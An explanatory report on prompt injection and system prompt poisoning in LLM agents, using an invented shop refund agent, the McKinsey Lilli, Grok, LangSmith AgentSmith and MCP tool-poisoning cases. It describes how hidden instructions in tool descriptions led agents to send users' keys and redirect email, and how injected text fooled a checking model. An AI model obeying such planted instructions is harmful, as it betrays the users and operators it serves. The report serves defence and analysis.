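# Prompt injection in LLM agents through prompt registries and runtime inputs

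## How an agent's instructions are stored, fetched and assembled

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions over several steps. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) describes the usual loop. At each step, the model receives a task, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions. It then writes either a reply or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its input values. The surrounding program carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Depending on its tools, an agent may search the web, edit files, send messages or move money.

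An agent gets all its direction as text from two sources. The operator, the company or person who runs the agent, writes standing instructions in advance and keeps them in a store. The rest is runtime input, meaning the messages, web pages, documents and tool results that come in while the agent works. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. An attacker can either plant such text in the runtime input or change the standing instructions in the store.

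From here on, this report uses an invented example of an online shop that runs an agent to handle refunds. The agent's standing instructions are kept in a central store, and customers contact the agent by email. It has two tools, one that looks up orders in a database and one that issues refunds.

### One refund request from start to finish

1. A customer's email comes in. The shop's application asks its prompt registry, a central store of named and versioned prompts, for the prompt "refund-agent" under the label "production". The registry finds the version to which that label currently points and returns the text.
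2. The text is a prompt template, a stored prompt with gaps in it. The application fills the gaps with the date, the shop's name and the current refund limit. The result is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which go ahead of anything the user writes.
3. The application adds a tool description for each tool. This gives the tool's name, an explanation in ordinary language of what it does, and the values it expects, such as an order number and an amount.
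4. It adds the customer's email, along with any passages from the shop's returns policy that a search of company documents has turned up.
5. The application sends all of this to the model as a single sequence of text, the context window. The model writes a call to the order-lookup tool.
6. The application runs the lookup, appends the order record to the sequence and sends the whole thing again. This time the model writes a call to the refund tool, for 40 euros, and the application pays.

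That sequence puts text from several people side by side in the context window, and the shop has reason to trust them to very different degrees. A member of staff wrote the template, an outside supplier may have written the tool descriptions, and a stranger wrote the email. The order record looks internal, but it may include a delivery note that the same stranger typed at the checkout.

The model produces text that names the refund tool, and the application acts on that text, so the model never accesses the payment system directly. Any checks the shop wants to make before paying a refund have to run after the model produces the text and before the application acts on it.

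### Versions and aliases

MLflow, an open-source platform for building AI applications, offers the kind of registry the refund agent uses. According to MLflow's *Prompt Registry*, each prompt has a name, a template with placeholders in double curly braces, and a series of numbered versions. Nobody can edit the template of an existing version, so a developer who wants different wording registers a new version, with an optional note on what changed, much as programmers commit changes to source code. MLflow's *Manage Prompt Lifecycles* argues for a separate store on the grounds that one project often contains many prompts, and following a single prompt through the history of the whole codebase is hard.

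An alias is a movable label, such as "production" or "staging", that points to one version of a prompt. *Use prompts in deployed applications*, Databricks' guide to its hosted form of MLflow, recommends loading prompts by alias rather than fixing a version number in the code. When the operator points "production" at a newer version, the live application's behaviour changes without anyone editing or redeploying its code. By default, MLflow keeps a prompt fetched by alias in memory for 60 seconds, so an application that loads its prompt for each request will pick up a moved alias within about a minute. MLflow keeps a prompt fetched by version number indefinitely, since that text cannot change.

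Immutability fixes the contents of version 7 but doesn't guarantee that version 7 is the one that runs. Someone can change the refund agent without editing version 7 by registering version 8 and moving the alias to it.

If an application requests a prompt by name alone, or with the reserved alias "latest", MLflow supplies the newest version. Anyone who can register a version can then change the live prompt without moving an alias. Model settings, such as which model to use and how much randomness to allow, stay editable after a version is created, and changes to them take effect at once. An operator who pins version 7 therefore fixes its wording but not which model is used. To roll back to an earlier prompt, the operator only has to point the alias at it, unless someone has deleted that version.

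Much of this looseness is deliberate. Databricks' *Prompt Registry* lists as a benefit that non-engineers can modify prompts through a web interface. A support manager at the shop could soften the refund agent's tone without a programmer's help. The edit would also skip any review and testing the shop applies to software releases, unless the shop has built an equivalent for prompts. Databricks controls access and keeps audit trails, but its current beta requires the same three permissions to view a prompt as to create one, including the right to manage the schema that holds the prompts.

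### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

SQL injection is a similar, older problem. It arises when a program builds a database query by joining its own text to a visitor's input. A visitor who types a fragment of query language can then get the database to execute it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command.

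In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison hoped for the same fix in language models, with separate channels for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already accepted a separate instruction and input, and that injection through the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that the fix was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the models' current architecture.

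A database uses a grammar to determine whether each character belongs to a command or a value, but a language model has no such stage. It predicts what comes next from the whole input sequence, so a directive in the system prompt and a directive in an email affect it in the same way, by making some continuations more likely than others. Chat formats label each message, for example as "system", "user" or "tool", and developers train models to give system text priority. This helps, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model has learned from examples how much weight to give them.

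Some applications don't use role labels to separate the operator's instructions from the user's input. The introductory example in Databricks' *Prompt Registry* puts the operator's instruction and the customer's question into one template and sends the result as a single message labeled "user". *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) calls such an instruction an implicit system prompt. Training a model to respect role labels cannot help here, because the operator's words and the customer's have the same label.

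Better labels would not remove another obstacle, which is that the refund agent is supposed to let the email influence it. A customer who asks for the refund to go to a different card is giving an instruction, and quite possibly a legitimate one. An instruction is an attack if its author lacks the authority to give it. That authority depends on who the author is and what the operator allows them to decide, and the wording may not reveal either.

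Dong and colleagues tested how well written rules and labels limit what a model discloses. They gave models an invented customer profile with age, gender, income bracket and occupation; a trusted policy on which of those fields the model could use; and an untrusted memo claiming that the task required them. All of this was in one labelled string, from which the model had to write a tool call for a product offer. They ran 120 calls, combining six strengths of memo, four strengths of policy and five model configurations. Every configuration disclosed fields in some calls, at rates from 20.8% to 75.0%. Disclosure fell from 66.7% under the weakest policy to 26.7% under the strictest, but the improvement was uneven across models. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed fields in 8 of 18 calls.

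The test was small, with one call for each combination, and no data left the test machine. The results are enough to show that a firmly worded rule changes the odds by an amount that depends on the model. An operator who changes the model but keeps the prompt cannot assume the same protection.

### How the terms arose

In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI under the name "command injection". It became widely known in September, when Riley Goodside published examples in which text submitted to GPT-3 for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. A recruitment startup soon released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users made it post absurdities and repeat its own instructions.

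Academic work began the same year, when Perez and Ribeiro showed that crafted prompts could hijack the goal of an application built on GPT-3 or extract its hidden instructions. In these early cases the attacker was the user typing the prompt. This is called direct prompt injection, and its victim is usually the operator, whose application does something they did not intend.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped the assumption that the attacker and the user are the same person. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page that a search assistant retrieves or an email that a model summarises for its recipient. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built for the purpose. They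 found that text on a web page could steer the assistant in the browser's sidebar even when the user could not see the text.

Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on real products but did not measure its frequency. They also expanded the list of possible attackers. An attacker had previously needed to use the application, but now only had to write something the application might read, and the person harmed could be a user who had done nothing unusual.

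System prompt poisoning goes after the store. Guo and Cai formalise it as follows. Let $M$ be the model, $f_M$ the function that turns a system prompt and a user prompt into an output, and $s^t$ the original system prompt. An attack is system prompt poisoning if it finds an altered prompt $s^p$ and a non-empty set $X$ of user prompts such that, for every $x$ in $X$,

$$f_M(s^p, x) \neq f_M(s^t, x).$$

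This definition is very broad. A support manager who corrects the refund limit also changes the output for some questions, and a model with some randomness can give two answers to the same prompt. The threat model has to supply the malicious intent, which is to cause degraded or harmful answers across requests that the attacker neither sees nor controls. The set $X$ is the useful part of the definition because the larger it is, the more the attacker has gained. An injected user message spoils the answer to that message or to similar ones, whereas a poisoned system prompt precedes every later request.

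Prompt injection is distinct from jailbreaking and prompt leakage. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past restrictions the developer has put on the model itself, such as a refusal to produce certain content, so it can happen even when there are no operator instructions to override. Prompt leakage is the disclosure of hidden instructions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as one of two aims an injection can have; the other is to replace the application's goal.

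### Attack classes compared

The classes differ most in what the attacker must be able to reach and in how many requests a success will touch.

| Attack class | Where the text enters | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user's own message | Ordinary use of the application | Usually that conversation | Mainly the operator |
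| Indirect injection | Emails, web pages, documents, tool results | A way to put text where the agent will read it | The task in hand, and again whenever the agent rereads the text | The user or operator for whom the agent is working |
| Memory or document-store poisoning | Saved memories and files that the agent searches | A way to get text saved there | Until someone finds and removes the entry | Anyone whose request retrieves it |
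| Poisoned shared component | Prompts, tool descriptions or rules files from outside | The ability to publish or alter an item in a shared collection | As long as adopters keep using the item | Every adopter, and their users |
| System prompt poisoning in the operator's own registry | The stored prompt, or the alias that selects it | Write access to the registry, or a flaw that gives it | Until the operator restores a sound version | Every user of every application that loads the prompt |

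Anyone with an email address can try indirect injection on the refund agent, and a successful attack would probably produce one improper refund. Changing the registry prompt requires credentials or a software flaw, but it would affect every customer who writes in from the next minute on. Attacks that require more access tend to affect more people, but this holds only roughly because an attack can move from one row to another. An email that gets its instructions written into the agent's memory starts as a single message and may go on to affect other people's requests.

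The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, covers the same ground in its Top 10 for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list in December 2025. Direct and indirect injection come under "Agent Goal Hijack", and attacks on memory and document stores under "Memory & Context Poisoning". Shared components come under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", which *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes as including prompts that an agent loads dynamically. A tampered prompt in the operator's own registry fits that description because the agent loads it at run time. The label is still awkward, because the text comes from inside the organisation and a review of outside suppliers would miss it.

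OWASP also keeps a list for LLM applications in general. The new edition, from August 2026, which OWASP (2026) links to the agent list, again ranks prompt injection first, based on practitioners' judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers were finding easier ways in, so the first place is better read as informed worry than as a measured rate of harm.

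### Attack success rates and adaptive attacks

Most measurements of prompt injection are reported as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on what the testers count. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, models disclosed profile fields in 60 of 120 calls (50%), but 30 of the 120 calls carried no explicit restriction. Among the 90 calls with a restriction, models disclosed fields in 40 (44%). Both figures count an attempt as a success if the model wrote a protected value into a tool call. A test that required the data to reach an outside server could give a lower rate for the same model.

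A low success rate per attempt can also mislead, because an attacker may try again. Suppose one hostile email in twenty gets an improper refund from the shop's agent. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends twenty emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one refund.

How to interpret any such figure also depends on whether the attackers knew which defence they faced. Attacks designed with that knowledge are called adaptive, and the first examples are as old as the name "prompt injection". Goodside proposed putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got through anyway. Others suggested asking a second model whether an injection had taken place. Willison reproduced an example by Marco Buono in which the hostile text also addressed the second model, and the second model failed to flag the injection. A defence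 that stops every attack in a collection older than itself has been tested only against attackers who had never seen it. The attack success rate from such a test is only a lower bound, because attackers who know the defence can use the same attacks and also devise new ones to get around it.

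## Changing a prompt inside an organisation's own registry

Someone who wants to change the refund agent's standing instructions can register new text or move the alias. New text, such as a version 8 with a higher refund limit, has no effect until the shop's application loads it.

To move the alias, the person points "production" at an existing version, such as a colleague's test draft or an old version that the shop withdrew because it made the agent pay out too readily. The text of every version stays the same, so anyone reviewing them afterwards will notice the change only by checking where the alias points.

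The shop might want to let many employees draft prompts but only a few put them live. MLflow's permissions have made that hard. MLflow stores prompts with the same machinery it uses for registered models, and its *Authentication with Username and Password* lists the same update permission for creating a model version and for setting an alias. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes finer controls, which since release 3.17 have let administrators grant rights over prompt versions separately from rights over the prompt that contains them. This is a step towards the division the shop wants, but such a grant covers every version the person can reach, so an administrator cannot use it to protect version 7 alone.

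These permissions, like the rule against editing an existing version, apply only to changes made through the registry. Someone who can write directly to the registry's database may be able to edit the text of version 7 without registering a version 8 or changing the alias.

### Why one change reaches every later session

The application puts the same stored prompt ahead of every customer's email, so an attacker who changes that prompt doesn't need to contact customers, guess what they will write or be there when they write it. The altered text is also labelled as system text from the operator, so training models to prioritise system text now helps the attacker.

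Ordinary release checks can miss the change because they run when code changes. In a typical release, a programmer proposes an edit, a colleague reviews it, automated tests run, and a deployment system installs the new build and records who released it. Moving an alias triggers none of these steps. The build that passed its tests keeps running, so comparing the installed files with the approved ones will show no difference, even if the agent now follows different instructions.

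An operator can still catch the change if the registry records who registered a version or moved an alias, and can require a second person to approve either step. Whether these measures help depends on how the unauthorised person got the power to make the change. The public cases involve insiders who bypassed review and a flaw in the application around the prompts. Stolen credentials are another obvious route, though there is less public evidence of their use.

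### A flaw in the surrounding application: McKinsey's Lilli

Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use its internal AI platform, Lilli, for chat, document analysis and searches of the firm's research. In February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, used its own AI agent to attack the platform. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with a domain name and no credentials, and within two hours it could read and write the entire production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the model usage cost $20.

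The agent first found public documentation for more than 200 of the platform's endpoints, the addresses where software sends it requests. Twenty-two of them required no login. One of these, which saved users' searches to the database, was open to SQL injection. The application handled the search values safely but inserted the field names directly into its database command. Error messages revealed a little more of the command's structure with each attempt, and after fifteen rounds the agent was receiving live data.

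CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 384,000 AI assistants that staff had set up, and 3.68 million passages from the document collection that Lilli searches for its answers. It says that Lilli's system prompts were in the same database and that the injection allowed writing as well as reading. An attacker could have rewritten the prompts with one request and no code release. CodeWall suggests that this could have skewed financial advice, removed safety rules or leaked confidential material through Lilli's answers.

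The number of writable prompts is less certain than press coverage suggests. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, as referring to "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall reports 95 configurations across 12 model types, a count that includes both prompts and model settings, and lists them among what it found outside the database. It does not say how many the agent could have overwritten.

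CodeWall reported that the prompts were writable but did not report changing any. It says it limited its testing to what it needed to confirm each weakness. Neither CodeWall nor McKinsey has reported a malicious rewrite by anyone else. The case is evidence that an attacker could have poisoned a system prompt, and the harms CodeWall lists are predictions.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March, the day after the discovery. On 2 March McKinsey's security chief replied, and the firm closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked the public documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. McKinsey told The Stack that it had confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. It also said that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics company, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or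 confidential client information.

A commentary on the case, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), points out that both companies could be right, because CodeWall stresses what its agent could reach, while McKinsey describes what investigators found had been accessed. CodeWall published no screenshots or queries, and its totals could be row counts from the database's metadata. The commentator finds the chain of flaws plausible but thinks CodeWall's post lacks the technical detail to establish full write access within two hours. McKinsey's finding is harder to reconcile with CodeWall's claim that the agent read individual employees' search histories and could see what they were working on, which for a consultant is often a client's business.

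Some evidence supports CodeWall's account. McKinsey confirmed that the vulnerability existed, and Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey could have objected to the statement that its prompts were writable, but this is Price's version, and CodeWall had a product to sell.

McKinsey also does not mention the prompts in its reply. The reply concerns access to client data, but somebody could rewrite a system prompt without reading any client data. Price says the firm's own tools and outside testers missed the flaw for more than two years. There is no sign of tampering during that time in the public record, but McKinsey has not said in its statement that it checked the prompts for tampering.

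CodeWall writes that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The commentary calls this too absolute, because a database can log every write and a company can keep earlier versions of its configuration or watch for odd behaviour. CodeWall does not describe Lilli's logging in detail, so its claim is better taken as a warning about systems without such records.

The two sides also disagree about whether CodeWall had permission. Price had asked a model to suggest well-known organisations with public policies on reporting vulnerabilities, and it suggested McKinsey. Price believes that following McKinsey's policy counted as authorisation. The commentator replies that a disclosure policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database, and that nobody has confirmed Lilli was within the policy's scope.

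Several security specialists object to calling this an AI hack. Michael D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, argues that public documentation, missing logins and an injectable database command are familiar software faults. Rai made the same point to The Stack, and the commentary considers the "AI platform" label good marketing. They are right about the initial access, which did not require tricking a language model. A defence against prompt injection in user messages would not have prevented it.

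D'Angelo, who co-founded the AI testing company Promptfoo, says the AI-specific part is what the attacker could reach afterwards. When a company keeps prompts, search settings and access rules as editable rows in a database, anyone who can write to it can change how the model behaves. The refund agent would have the same problem if the shop kept its prompts in the database behind its website. A fault in the site's search box could then let a stranger raise the refund limit, however carefully the shop had assigned roles in its registry.

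### Insiders who skip review: Grok

Somebody changed a live prompt for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In May 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat, which printed xAI's statement in full, gives the example of a user who asked why enterprise software is hard to replace.

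According to xAI, the only source for this explanation, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, in breach of its policies. VentureBeat describes Grok adding the same commentary to nearly every thread, whatever the subject, as would be expected when a single prompt precedes every reply.

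xAI's release process covered prompts, whereas a moved alias can fall outside such a process. The company said it already had a code review process for prompt changes and that this process "was circumvented", but it did not explain how. VentureBeat notes that xAI also withheld the name of whoever was responsible and the details of what had changed. Without the wording, outsiders could not tell which of Grok's answers the change had caused. When Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was the cause.

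The statement does not directly accuse an employee, although xAI's promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests that one was responsible. A reply from Grok to a user said that a "rogue employee" had made the change. That reply is not independent evidence, because a chatbot can repeat or embellish what people have posted about an incident and has no direct access to the company's investigation.

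According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said it had investigated and reversed the change. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each revision. It also promised further checks on employees' access to the prompt and a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

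A similar episode occurred three months earlier, in February 2025, when users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company withdrew the instruction after users pointed it out.

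Babuschkin was describing a well-meant change, so the February incident is a better example of weak control than of an attack. One person could change what the chatbot told the public about the company's owner without a colleague's approval. By May, xAI said it had a review process, but someone still got round it. A rule that requires review protects a prompt only if the system blocks changes that have not passed review.

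Outsiders spotted both changes. In February they could read the offending instruction because xAI let users see the prompt. In May the replies were so out of place that people could tell something was wrong without seeing the prompt. If someone had instead slightly biased Grok's answers on one narrow subject, users might have taken much longer to notice. Similarly, customers would soon complain if the refund agent refused every refund, but few would report it for paying slightly too much.

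Publishing the prompts helps with the subtler changes, as long as the published text is the text in use. xAI set up a public repository of Grok's prompts, but in July 2025 Willison found that its history did not contain a system prompt line that Grok's operators had blamed for a series of antisemitic posts. xAI was copying prompts into the repository by hand, so someone could change the live prompt without updating the public copy. Willison recommended updating the repository automatically at each deployment.

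### Stolen credentials and flaws in the registry software

An attacker with an employee's password can make any change the employee could. The registry will accept the new version or moved alias as valid and record the change under the employee's name. There seems to be no clear public case of someone using stolen credentials to alter a registry prompt, but some common settings would make such an attack easier.

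In the open-source edition of MLflow, password login is off unless the operator turns it on when starting the server. The first time the operator does this, MLflow creates an administrator account with a default password published in its documentation, which advises changing it quickly. The login page does not limit login attempts. If users save their login details in MLflow's credentials file, the file stores the password unencrypted, so anyone who can read it can act as them.

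The default password also has an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) lists version 3.4.0 as affected and describes how a remote attacker could use the built-in credentials to get past the login and run code as the administrator. Administrators have unrestricted access to everything on an MLflow server, so of the flaws OSV recorded for MLflow in 2026, this one comes closest to giving an attacker control of the prompts. The entry does not report that anyone used it to control prompts.

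Other flaws from the same year gave narrower powers:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) concerns a request that carries the tag MLflow uses to mark prompts. The tag caused the server to skip a safety check, and an attacker with no login could then read any file on the server. The flaw allowed reading only.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) covers servers that store and deliver users' files. Missing permission checks let one user overwrite another's files, including trained models, and a victim who loaded a tampered model could end up running the attacker's code. The entry does not mention prompts.
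- Some operators had switched on login and were still exposed. In OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026), the login check covered only some of the server's addresses, and strangers could submit or cancel jobs, read their results and add false records of application activity.
- A flaw in MLflow's built-in assistant, which OSV's *CVE-2026-2611* (2026) describes, let an attacker change the assistant's configuration and then run commands through its coding agent. The attacker changed settings there, and the entry does not say that stored prompts were within reach.

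The MLflow developers fixed these four in version 3.10.0. The entries show that a prompt registry can have the same kinds of faults in passwords, permissions and file handling as other server software, so an operator has to keep it patched. None of them shows that anyone tampered with a prompt. Another missing permission check came to light in August 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-69146* (2026), in versions from 3.13.0 up to the fix in 3.15.0, any logged-in user could add false dataset records to someone else's experiment.

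## Prompts, tool descriptions and rules files taken from shared collections

The shop may not have written all of the refund agent's instructions. A developer could have started from a prompt in a public library, connected a courier's parcel-tracking tool along with its description, and built the application with a coding agent that follows a rules file copied from another project. An outsider who controls any of these texts can influence the agent or its code without a password for the shop's registry, because the shop adds the text itself.

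Somebody at the shop presumably approved each item when installing it, but they may have seen only a name and a short summary, and the item may change later. If the shop keeps its own copy, the text stays as it was when approved, so it misses later corrections. If the application loads the text from its publisher each time, it receives both corrections and attacks, often without anyone at the shop approving the new version.

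### Public prompt hubs

LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building, testing and monitoring LLM applications, includes a public library called the Prompt Hub, where users share prompts and ready-made agents. Sasi Levi and Gal Moyal of the security company Noma found that a shared agent could include a network setting as well as its prompt text. According to The Hacker News, this setting specified a proxy, a server that relays traffic, and the uploader could choose a server they controlled. When other people tried the agent, their prompts, documents, images and voice recordings passed through that server, as did their API keys, which can be used to access OpenAI's models and run up charges.

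Noma called the flaw AgentSmith. It scores 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software vulnerabilities. Such an agent's prompt could be harmless, so a reviewer who read only the prompt would find nothing wrong. A company that cloned the agent into its own account would also copy the setting, and the leak would continue as long as the company used the agent.

Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* points out that the proxy could also change the model's answers on their way back. A hostile proxy could replace the refund agent's call for 40 euros with one for 400, and the application would receive it in the usual form. Training the model to resist injected instructions would not help, because the proxy changes the call after the model has produced it.

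Noma reported the flaw to LangChain on 29 October 2024. LangChain fixed it on 6 November, and the public learned of it in June 2025. LangSmith now warns users who try to clone an agent with custom proxy settings and shows a permanent banner on the agent's page. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* quotes a statement in which LangChain said the flaw was confined to public sharing and did not affect private agents, enterprise deployments or the core platform. LangChain said the flaw affected only those who "actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts", a small subset of its users.

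That is probably accurate, but before the fix those users had no warning that a prompt could also control where their data was sent. Neither company found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and Alger (2025), in *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses*, also reports none. LangChain could readily look for suspicious settings because it runs the hub. A victim would have had more difficulty detecting an attack, because a proxy that only copies traffic still returns normal answers.

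A related problem in the LangSmith SDK, the code library that applications use to fetch prompts from the platform, became public in May 2026. GitLab's advisory, *LangSmith SDK* (2026), is dated 13 May. The CVE Program's official record, *Public prompt pull deserializes untrusted manifests without trust boundary warning* (2026), followed two weeks later as CVE-2026-45134, with a severity of 7.1.

OSV's *LangSmith SDK* gives the fullest explanation. A prompt file on LangSmith can contain descriptions of program objects as well as wording. When an application fetches the file, the library builds those objects from the values in it. Those values can choose the model, add headers to each request or set the address the application sends its requests to. LangChain intended these features. The flaw was that the library treated a stranger's file like one from the developer's own organisation.

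Such a "prompt" is executable configuration. A malicious one could redirect traffic to an attacker's server, exposing the application's system prompt, retrieved documents and model provider credentials. It could also contain hostile instructions. If the developer had turned on an optional setting, the file could read the application's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys.

An application was exposed only if it fetched a public prompt by its owner's name, an untrusted or hijacked account had published or changed that prompt, and the developer used it without checking the contents. A publisher's good reputation offers limited protection because someone may have taken over the account. The CVE record, as updated on 2 June, lists no exploitation.

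The score of 7.1 reflects a high rating for loss of confidentiality and a low rating for loss of integrity (unauthorised changes to data or behaviour). Those ratings may suit an application that only answers questions. But if an agent can issue refunds, altered instructions could cause it to move money, so the shop would have reason to rate the integrity risk higher.

LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0 of the library for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript and TypeScript. Developers must now set an option whose name begins with "dangerously" before the library will fetch another account's public prompt. According to the advisory, developers should set it only after reviewing the prompt's contents. But the option stays in the code, so an application that always fetches the newest version will also accept whatever the publisher uploads next, without the developer having to approve it again.

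Applications can load prompts from the developer's own organisation without the new option, so someone with a leaked LangSmith key or a colleague's account can still push a malicious prompt that loads without any extra warning. The advisory leaves protecting keys and accounts, and reviewing prompts, to the organisation. Stolen credentials could do more damage here than in a registry that stores only prompt text, because an attacker could change where the refund agent sends customers' emails as well as what it does with them.

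### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The supplier of a tool runs an MCP server, and the agent's application (the client) requests a list of tools from that server. The client then puts the supplier's tool descriptions into the context window alongside the operator's instructions.

In April 2025, two experiments with the coding agent Cursor showed what a hostile tool description could do. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes the first, in which researchers connected a tool that appeared to do simple addition but had further instructions in its description. The agent followed these instructions, reading the user's private login keys and a file of credentials for other tools, then sending both to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its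 confirmation window did not show the keys.

The second experiment added a trusted tool for sending email. The hostile addition tool's description alone made the agent send every message to the attacker's address, even when the user named another recipient. The agent did not have to call the addition tool, so a log of tool calls could list only the email tool. At the shop, the courier's tracking tool cannot reach the payment system, but its description is in the same context window as the refund tool's. A hostile line in the tracking tool's description could therefore affect refunds.

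In both experiments the descriptions were hostile from the start. Invariant Labs also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, and compared it to harmful updates in public software package collections. The company tested this the same month, according to the security vendor PolicyLayer. Its test server offered Cursor a harmless tool on first launch and changed the description on the second. The new description contained instructions for the agent to forward the user's chat history through a separately connected WhatsApp tool. The attack would work on any client that remembers an approval without checking whether the description has changed.

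The researchers ran these demonstrations on their own set-ups and did not report success rates. The results show that a popular product had this weakness in 2025, but a current model might follow such descriptions less often.

Microsoft (2026) describes the same pattern in a company's finance department, where an agent helps analysts with supplier invoices and uses an outside service to check bank details. The manager responsible approves the service for production without a separate security review. Later, a developer at the service's supplier changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent gathers the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them with its request. The service returns a plausible answer, and the analyst notices nothing.

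The attack in the finance story stays within existing permissions. The company had approved the tool, the analyst was entitled to see the invoices, and the agent was allowed to contact the service. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but gives no details of any affected organisation. The story is best read as a worked example, and it does not show how common the attacks are. Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed tool description as strictly as a changed system prompt.

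MCP has changed since Invariant Labs' tests, though mostly in other respects. A server can add labels called annotations to its tools, for example to indicate that a tool only reads data or that it may delete something. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explained in March that clients must distrust these labels unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. They also wrote that most clients still trust every installed server equally.

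A larger revision followed on 28 July. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement describes simpler connections, stricter login rules and tool lists that clients can store for a time. The login rules make it harder to trick a client into using the wrong login service, but they don't protect against a correctly identified supplier who turns hostile or whose server an attacker has taken over.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol requires a server to state how long its tool list stays fresh and lets a client ask the server to announce changes. These features help the client keep its list up to date, but they don't show whether a tool's current description matches the one the user approved, and the announcement comes from the same server that made the change. The revision's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no requirement for new approval when a description changes,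 and no signature or content hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) for detecting the change.

Developers have proposed such a fingerprint for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from an independent project, listed the proposal as still open on 1 May, and the July changelog does not include it. The Model Context Protocol security group's agenda includes the question of whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again or a security event. Each answer has drawbacks. Suppliers also change descriptions to correct mistakes and add options, and people who have to approve every small edit may soon stop reading the edits.

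For now, client developers decide whether to tell users when a tool's description changes. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications make clear which tools the model can use. A client can therefore follow the protocol and still accept a changed description without telling anyone.

### Rules files and skills for coding agents

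Coding agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot take standing instructions, such as which programming style to follow or which tests to run, from rules files stored with a project's code. Downloading a project also downloads its rules files, so a developer who opens a stranger's code with an agent may be giving the agent the stranger's instructions. Many developers also copy useful rules files into their own projects.

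*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories to find out how such files spread and how often people revise them. The main finding is that 10.1% of the files compared were exact duplicates of files in other, independent repositories. This figure excludes groups of copies that arose only because someone had forked a repository (made a linked copy of the whole project). With forks included, the share was 18.75%.

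Madatha presents the 10.1% as evidence that agent configurations circulate as undeclared shared components. But the figure covers about 30,581 files, of which 24,436 are GitHub Actions workflows, which automate jobs such as testing and releasing code. Only 6,145 are instructions or settings for AI agents. The 3,075 duplicates could include anywhere from none of these agent files to half of them. Developers clearly copy configuration between projects, but the 10.1% is not a measured duplication rate for agents' rules.

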